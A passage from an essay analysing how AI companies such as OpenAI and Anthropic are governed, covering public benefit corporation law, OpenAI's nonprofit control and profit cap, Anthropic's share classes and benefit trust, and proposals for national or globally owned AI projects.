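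The people the company is supposed to benefit cannot sue its directors for neglecting its public mission, though someone injured by an AI system can sue over the injury under ordinary law. Bostrom suggests that foreign governments could sue a public benefit corporation that neglected its mission, but they would have to buy shares first. A shareholder who sues is also more likely to want a higher share price than a more generous company.

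The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. It doesn't have to publish this report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or internal rules require it to.

Delaware's courts have rarely ruled on the duty to balance, so nobody knows exactly what would breach it. Since 2020, a company has also been able to stop being a public benefit corporation with only the board's approval and a simple majority of the votes, unless its charter requires a larger majority. Musk's xAI started in 2023 as a public benefit corporation under a similar Nevada law and had dropped that status by May 2024.

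Directors who sacrifice profit therefore have a good legal defence, but outsiders have almost no legal way to make them do it. Any stronger constraint has to come from what each company has added to its structure.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and the cap on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders and could not pay its profits to anyone. State attorneys general can sue a nonprofit that uses its assets for private gain. Nonprofit status was a fairly strong legal commitment to the public, but it made raising money difficult. The founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI received a little over $130 million in donations.

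In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take money from investors but capped their profits. An early investor who put in $10 million could receive at most 100 times as much, or $1 billion. If her share of the profits came to $5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion, but if it came to $600 million, she would keep all of it. The cap would give the public nothing unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments in history. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI planned to raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025, which would have taken a limit of 100 times to about 620 times after ten years.

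The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Most directors could not own a stake in it, and only those without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". On paper, this board had more freedom to put the public first than the board of almost any other technology company.

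### The board that dismissed Altman

The board used its power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no details. The other two directors were Altman and Brockman, and Brockman resigned from the company the same day.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also had a financial reason to end the crisis, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four who had dismissed him left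 the board.

In selectorate theory's terms, the legal documents were misleading about whose support Altman needed. He had lost a majority of the board but kept the support of the employees and of the company that supplied the computing power. The directors could have carried on without him, but nearly all the employees might have left.

Another board might still succeed in dismissing the head of a leading AI company. OpenAI's directors had not prepared the staff or Microsoft for Altman's dismissal, and could not or would not explain what he had done. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. If the board had shown employees convincing evidence of a danger to the public, some of them would probably have sided with it.

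If AGI could do the staff's work and obeyed the board rather than the chief executive, the staff could no longer protect him from the board by threatening to resign together.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, the company announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

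The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation can acquire more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time, however small its share of the profits becomes as OpenAI sells more stock.

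Replacing the cap on investors' returns with an ordinary stake helps the public in some cases and hurts it in others. If investors had put in $10 billion, with returns on all of it capped at 100 times the amount invested, they could have received at most $1 trillion.

| Total paid out by the company | Nonprofit's amount under the cap | Nonprofit's amount with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
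| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example the nonprofit does better with the stake up to about $1.35 trillion and with the cap above that. The right to extra shares would narrow the difference at the top. But under the old structure, OpenAI promised the public the most if one company earned a large part of the world's income from AGI. It gave up that promise when that outcome was starting to look less far-fetched.

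The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring on several conditions:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can require the company to reduce a model's risks, and can halt its release.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings.
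- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to how it is governed.

These conditions go further than Delaware law. An ordinary public benefit corporation may weigh a risk of disaster against profit, but OpenAI's directors are supposed to disregard profit when considering such a risk. The committee can also stop a release without first replacing anyone.

The weakness is that the foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The foundation's directors therefore have little of the personal motive to resist that Madison wanted, because one who objects to the company's conduct may be objecting to his own decision. The attorneys general are more independent, but they answer to voters in only two American states and would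 have to find out about a breach before they could act.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he helped fund into a business for private gain. OpenAI denied this and said he was trying to hurt a competitor. The case went to trial in California in spring 2026.

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI in May, but only because he had sued after the deadline set by the statute of limitations. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so it is not evidence for either side. To win on appeal, Musk would first have to show that he had sued in time.

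The plaintiff suing OpenAI could be a rival and still have a good case. Either way, the trial shows how much a charity's intended beneficiaries depend on other people to defend their interests. The public had no claim of its own to bring. The private plaintiff with enough money and a plausible legal connection to OpenAI owned a competing AI company. The trial began about seven years after OpenAI changed from nonprofit to capped profit.

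### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has never had a nonprofit parent. Instead, it has divided its shares into five classes, a structure its prospectus calls "novel". The classes separate voting power from the right to profits, whereas in most companies owning more shares brings more of both.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
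| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than those co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five members, who choose their own successors. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and says the trustees own no part of the company. They include Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank during the 2008 financial crisis, and the physicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members might be excellent at spotting conflicts of interest and still have to rely on Anthropic's researchers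 to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

Trustees serve one-year terms, and Zinner reports that they can be reappointed any number of times. Before appointing anyone, they must notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on this committee, according to KSL. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on it, but they exempt a company when a single shareholder, in this case the trust, controls a majority of its board. The advance notice gives the company's leaders time to argue but does not give them a veto.

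The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, a company in which each of the seven co-founders has one vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can decide how to cast the share's 50.1% of the votes, though Libnanews' *Anthropic* notes that some decisions need more than a simple majority. Each founder also owns ordinary shares, which carry 1.6% of the total votes according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven agree, they therefore cast about 61% of the votes on general matters.

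This spreads power more widely than in a company with one dominant founder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts it with SpaceX, whose own stock market listing concentrated power with Musk. Dario Amodei could lose a vote if four of his colleagues opposed him. But the seven left OpenAI together and have stayed together since, and two are siblings, so they are less likely to check one another than seven people with separate loyalties would be.

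The founders' votes elect three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. However, Zinner reports that the trust needs an additional approval to fill one of its four seats. If that seat stayed empty, the trust would not have a majority, because it and the founders would each have chosen three directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's seats was empty in early October and that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. If the same rule applies now, leaving the seat unfilled would let Amodei decide whenever the two groups disagreed.

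If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the founders' special share without payment. Ordinary shareholders would then elect three directors, and the trust would still elect four. The board would also switch to three-year terms, with only about a third of the seats up for election each year, so a hostile buyer would need more than one election to replace most of the directors even if the trust no longer existed.

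### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large. loops found no such rule in the charter that applied before the listing. That charter required both the trust's own agreement and a supermajority of several classes of shares to convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one. Any way of overruling the trustees must therefore have been in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not made public.

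Mowshowitz reads the October 2026 prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. The new Class E shares fit this reading because they give employees a vote on a few matters and nothing else. The prospectus's cover confirms that employees will have such votes but does not list the matters.

If Mowshowitz is right, the founders cannot get rid of the trust by themselves. That is a real protection, but its strength depends on Anthropic's employees. Many joined because they care about safety, and they might refuse to help a founder who wanted to abandon it. But they also own shares or options, so a trust that kept delaying new models would cost them money. OpenAI's staff faced a similar choice in 2023, and nearly all supported the chief executive against the board that was supposed to protect the mission.

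There is a reasonable case for letting the trustees be overruled, since they appoint one another and nobody elected them. Without an override, three people could take over the board majority of one of the world's most powerful companies and keep it indefinitely. But an override held by founders and employees protects the people who run Anthropic from the trust and does nothing for people outside the company.

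### Holding back a profitable model

Suppose that in 2027 Anthropic finishes a model that would earn $10 billion in its first year but might help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei wants to keep it from customers.

He does not need the shareholders' permission, because managers and directors decide what a company sells. If the board supports him, an unhappy investor with $2 million of shares can sue, but the directors should win if they studied the evidence and had nothing personal to gain. Investors can vote against the three directors who come up for general election, but the founders can outvote the investors.

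Investors can also sell their shares. If the company is worth $2 trillion, a $10 billion loss is only 0.5% of its value, so the price should hardly move unless investors expect many more decisions like this one. Two of Anthropic's suppliers, Amazon and Google, own 14.6% and 13.4% of its stock. Zinner observes that suppliers' contracts also give them rights that their shares do not, for example over when Anthropic can draw on their financing. He adds that having these rights is not evidence that anyone has used them to pressure the company. Overall, Amodei could probably withhold the model.

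Suppose Amodei wants to release the model and the trustees think this is too dangerous. The trust cannot order him to stop, and according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it cannot dismiss him directly. It would have to persuade the four directors it elected, or replace them with people who agreed. The new directors would need to understand the evidence and then outvote the other three. This might take a few days if the trustees had candidates ready, but releasing a model takes less than a day. The founders and employees might also overrule the trust, and employees could threaten to leave.

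The trustees would be in an even weaker position if Anthropic used the model only internally. They would have the same powers, but they could not learn about the model from a product announcement, so they would depend on someone inside the company to tell them what it was doing.

Anthropic's structure gives a cautious chief executive nearly everything he needs, but a reckless one might get past the several obstacles it sets. OpenAI's safety committee could halt a release, which is a quicker and clearer power. But the committee belongs to a foundation whose board shares many members with the company's, while Anthropic's trustees are separate from its directors. A better structure would combine the committee's power to halt releases with the trustees' independence.

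### Companies without a public purpose

Other leading developers have no special structure for protecting the public. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold slightly more than half its votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's votes but only about 13% of its shares. Musk controls SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* says such arrangements are common in technology companies and protect founders from shareholders.

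A founder with a majority of the votes can sacrifice profit for the public, within limits. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the founders of the advertising site Craigslist, who had run it largely as a community service and tried to protect that approach from their shareholder eBay. He held that directors of a for-profit company could not openly pursue a goal other than value for its shareholders. In practice, directors can defend most generous decisions by saying that the company will benefit in the long run, but a chief executive who said that a decision would only help outsiders would have a harder time defending it.

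The law is even less favourable to outsiders who want such a company to behave better. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that its directors should consider the harm its products might do to the wider economy, because most of its investors also owned shares in other companies. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2024 and held that directors owe their duty to investors as shareholders of that company. If an AI company's haste endangered everyone else's property, its directors would, by the same reasoning, have no duty to slow down to protect investors' other holdings.

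Outside shareholders cannot do much by voting either. The Straits Times reports that activists tried for years to raise the issue of children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and that in August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion over it.

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence in controlling powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to one. By then DeepMind depended on Google's money and computers and had little to bargain with, which is another reason to settle a company's legal structure before it becomes valuable.

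Anthropic's structure borrows from these companies. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares it with that of the New York Times. The family that has long owned the newspaper elects most of its directors through a trust, so that investors cannot tell journalists what to write. This precedent is encouraging because the arrangement has lasted for decades in a listed company. But the family wants the newspaper to succeed, and readers pay for its independent journalism, whereas Anthropic's trustees may have to defend a decision that does not benefit the company.

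### Whose interests a different project would bring in

All these structures leave the choice with a few people in one company. Several proposals would instead change who owns the project or votes on what it does.

| Design | Who has a say | Who gets a financial return | Who has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government and, at best, its voters | That country | Everyone else |
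| Project like CERN | Member governments, with one vote each | Nobody directly, since it publishes its results | People in other countries |
| Project like Intelsat | Members, according to how much they invest and use | Members, in the same proportions | Countries that cannot afford to join |
| Open global investment | Shareholders and the host government | Shareholders and the governments that tax them | People with no savings and no government that acts for them |

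A national project would replace shareholders with voters, who are far more numerous and have equal votes. That is an improvement for citizens if the government remains democratic and citizens know what it is doing. People abroad would have no vote and would lose the chance to buy shares.

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954. Its founding treaty bars military work and requires it to make its results available to everyone. An AGI project that shared its results this way would provide public benefit in the narrow sense, because people in non-member countries could use them without giving anything in return. But it would also give AGI to anyone who wanted to make weapons with it. A "CERN for AI" would therefore probably have to keep its models secret, and outsiders would then depend on the members' goodwill.

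Intelsat, the satellite communications organization, is a more realistic model for a country that leads in a technology. When it began in 1964, an American company held about 61% of the votes. Other countries gained influence as they used the system more, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share at 40%. The United States accepted this partly because a network for international calls is useless unless other countries connect to it. A government with AGI would not need foreign users in the same way, so it would have less reason to give up its majority.

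Bostrom's open global investment model starts from today's companies. Investors from every country, including rival ones, could buy shares in a company building AGI. In one version, a single country could own up to 20%. The host government would regulate the company but promise not to seize it, force out foreign shareholders or tax it punitively. Bostrom leaves open whether there would be a single AGI company, which governments would help to gain a big lead, or several competing ones.

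He gives three main reasons for the model. Courts and officials already know how to protect property, so it relies less on untested institutions than a new international body would. Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a personal interest in keeping the arrangement, and rivals who owned part of the first AGI would have less reason to race against it. The model also requires few changes, which matters if AGI might arrive soon.

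Bostrom also argues that the model would be more equal than an American national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If the 4.2% of people who are American had equal stakes and everyone else had none, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92.

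That comparison is fair to the national project, since it assumes all Americans would benefit equally. But a lower coefficient doesn't mean the poorest people get more. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues that they would have even less under most realistic alternatives. He suggests that charities and governments could buy shares for them, which would help only if someone provided the money.

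New shareholders would also have to pay for their gains. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of building AGI and being worth $20 trillion, and will otherwise be worth nothing. A fair price for the whole company today is $2 trillion, so people who buy at that price will break even on average. The founders and early investors already have the expected profit. Shares could still be valuable as insurance. Someone who invests $1,000 gets $10,000 if the company succeeds, which is also when AI is most likely to take her job.

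Owning shares may not give people much control. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares have one vote, some ten and some a thousand, and founders might hold the thousand-vote shares. If those made up 1% of all shares and one-vote shares made up the other 99%, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer votes to be spread widely too, but founders have no obvious reason to agree.

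Bostrom had written that the existing system already roughly approximated his model, and Anthropic's listing brought it closer, because far more people can now buy a share. But Zinner puts the main public offering at about $81 billion, only about 4% of a company worth almost $2 trillion. The buyers share in the profits, while the founders and the trust still choose all seven directors.

If shareholders did have the votes, many might favour caution, since AGI would affect more than their savings. A teacher with $5,000 of shares would gain $5,000 if a reckless release doubled the share price, but she could lose her life if it went badly. She has a much stronger reason to vote for caution than a fund manager whose bonus depends on this year's returns. But most small investors own shares through funds, so the fund manager would often cast their votes.

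The host government's promise is the weakest part of the proposal. A government has little reason to seize an AI company today, but would have a much stronger one if the company had AGI. Bostrom wants to discourage seizure by placing data centres in several countries, which could take control of the ones on their soil if the host broke its word. He also imagines hardware that a group of governments could jointly switch off. These measures might deter a government that still feared its rivals' reaction, but data centres abroad would give spies more places to steal the AI model from. The US government already limits foreign investment in sensitive technology, and in 2026 it threatened to use emergency powers over two clauses in a contract with Anthropic. It would have to become far more trusting to let Chinese investors own a fifth of the company about to build AGI.
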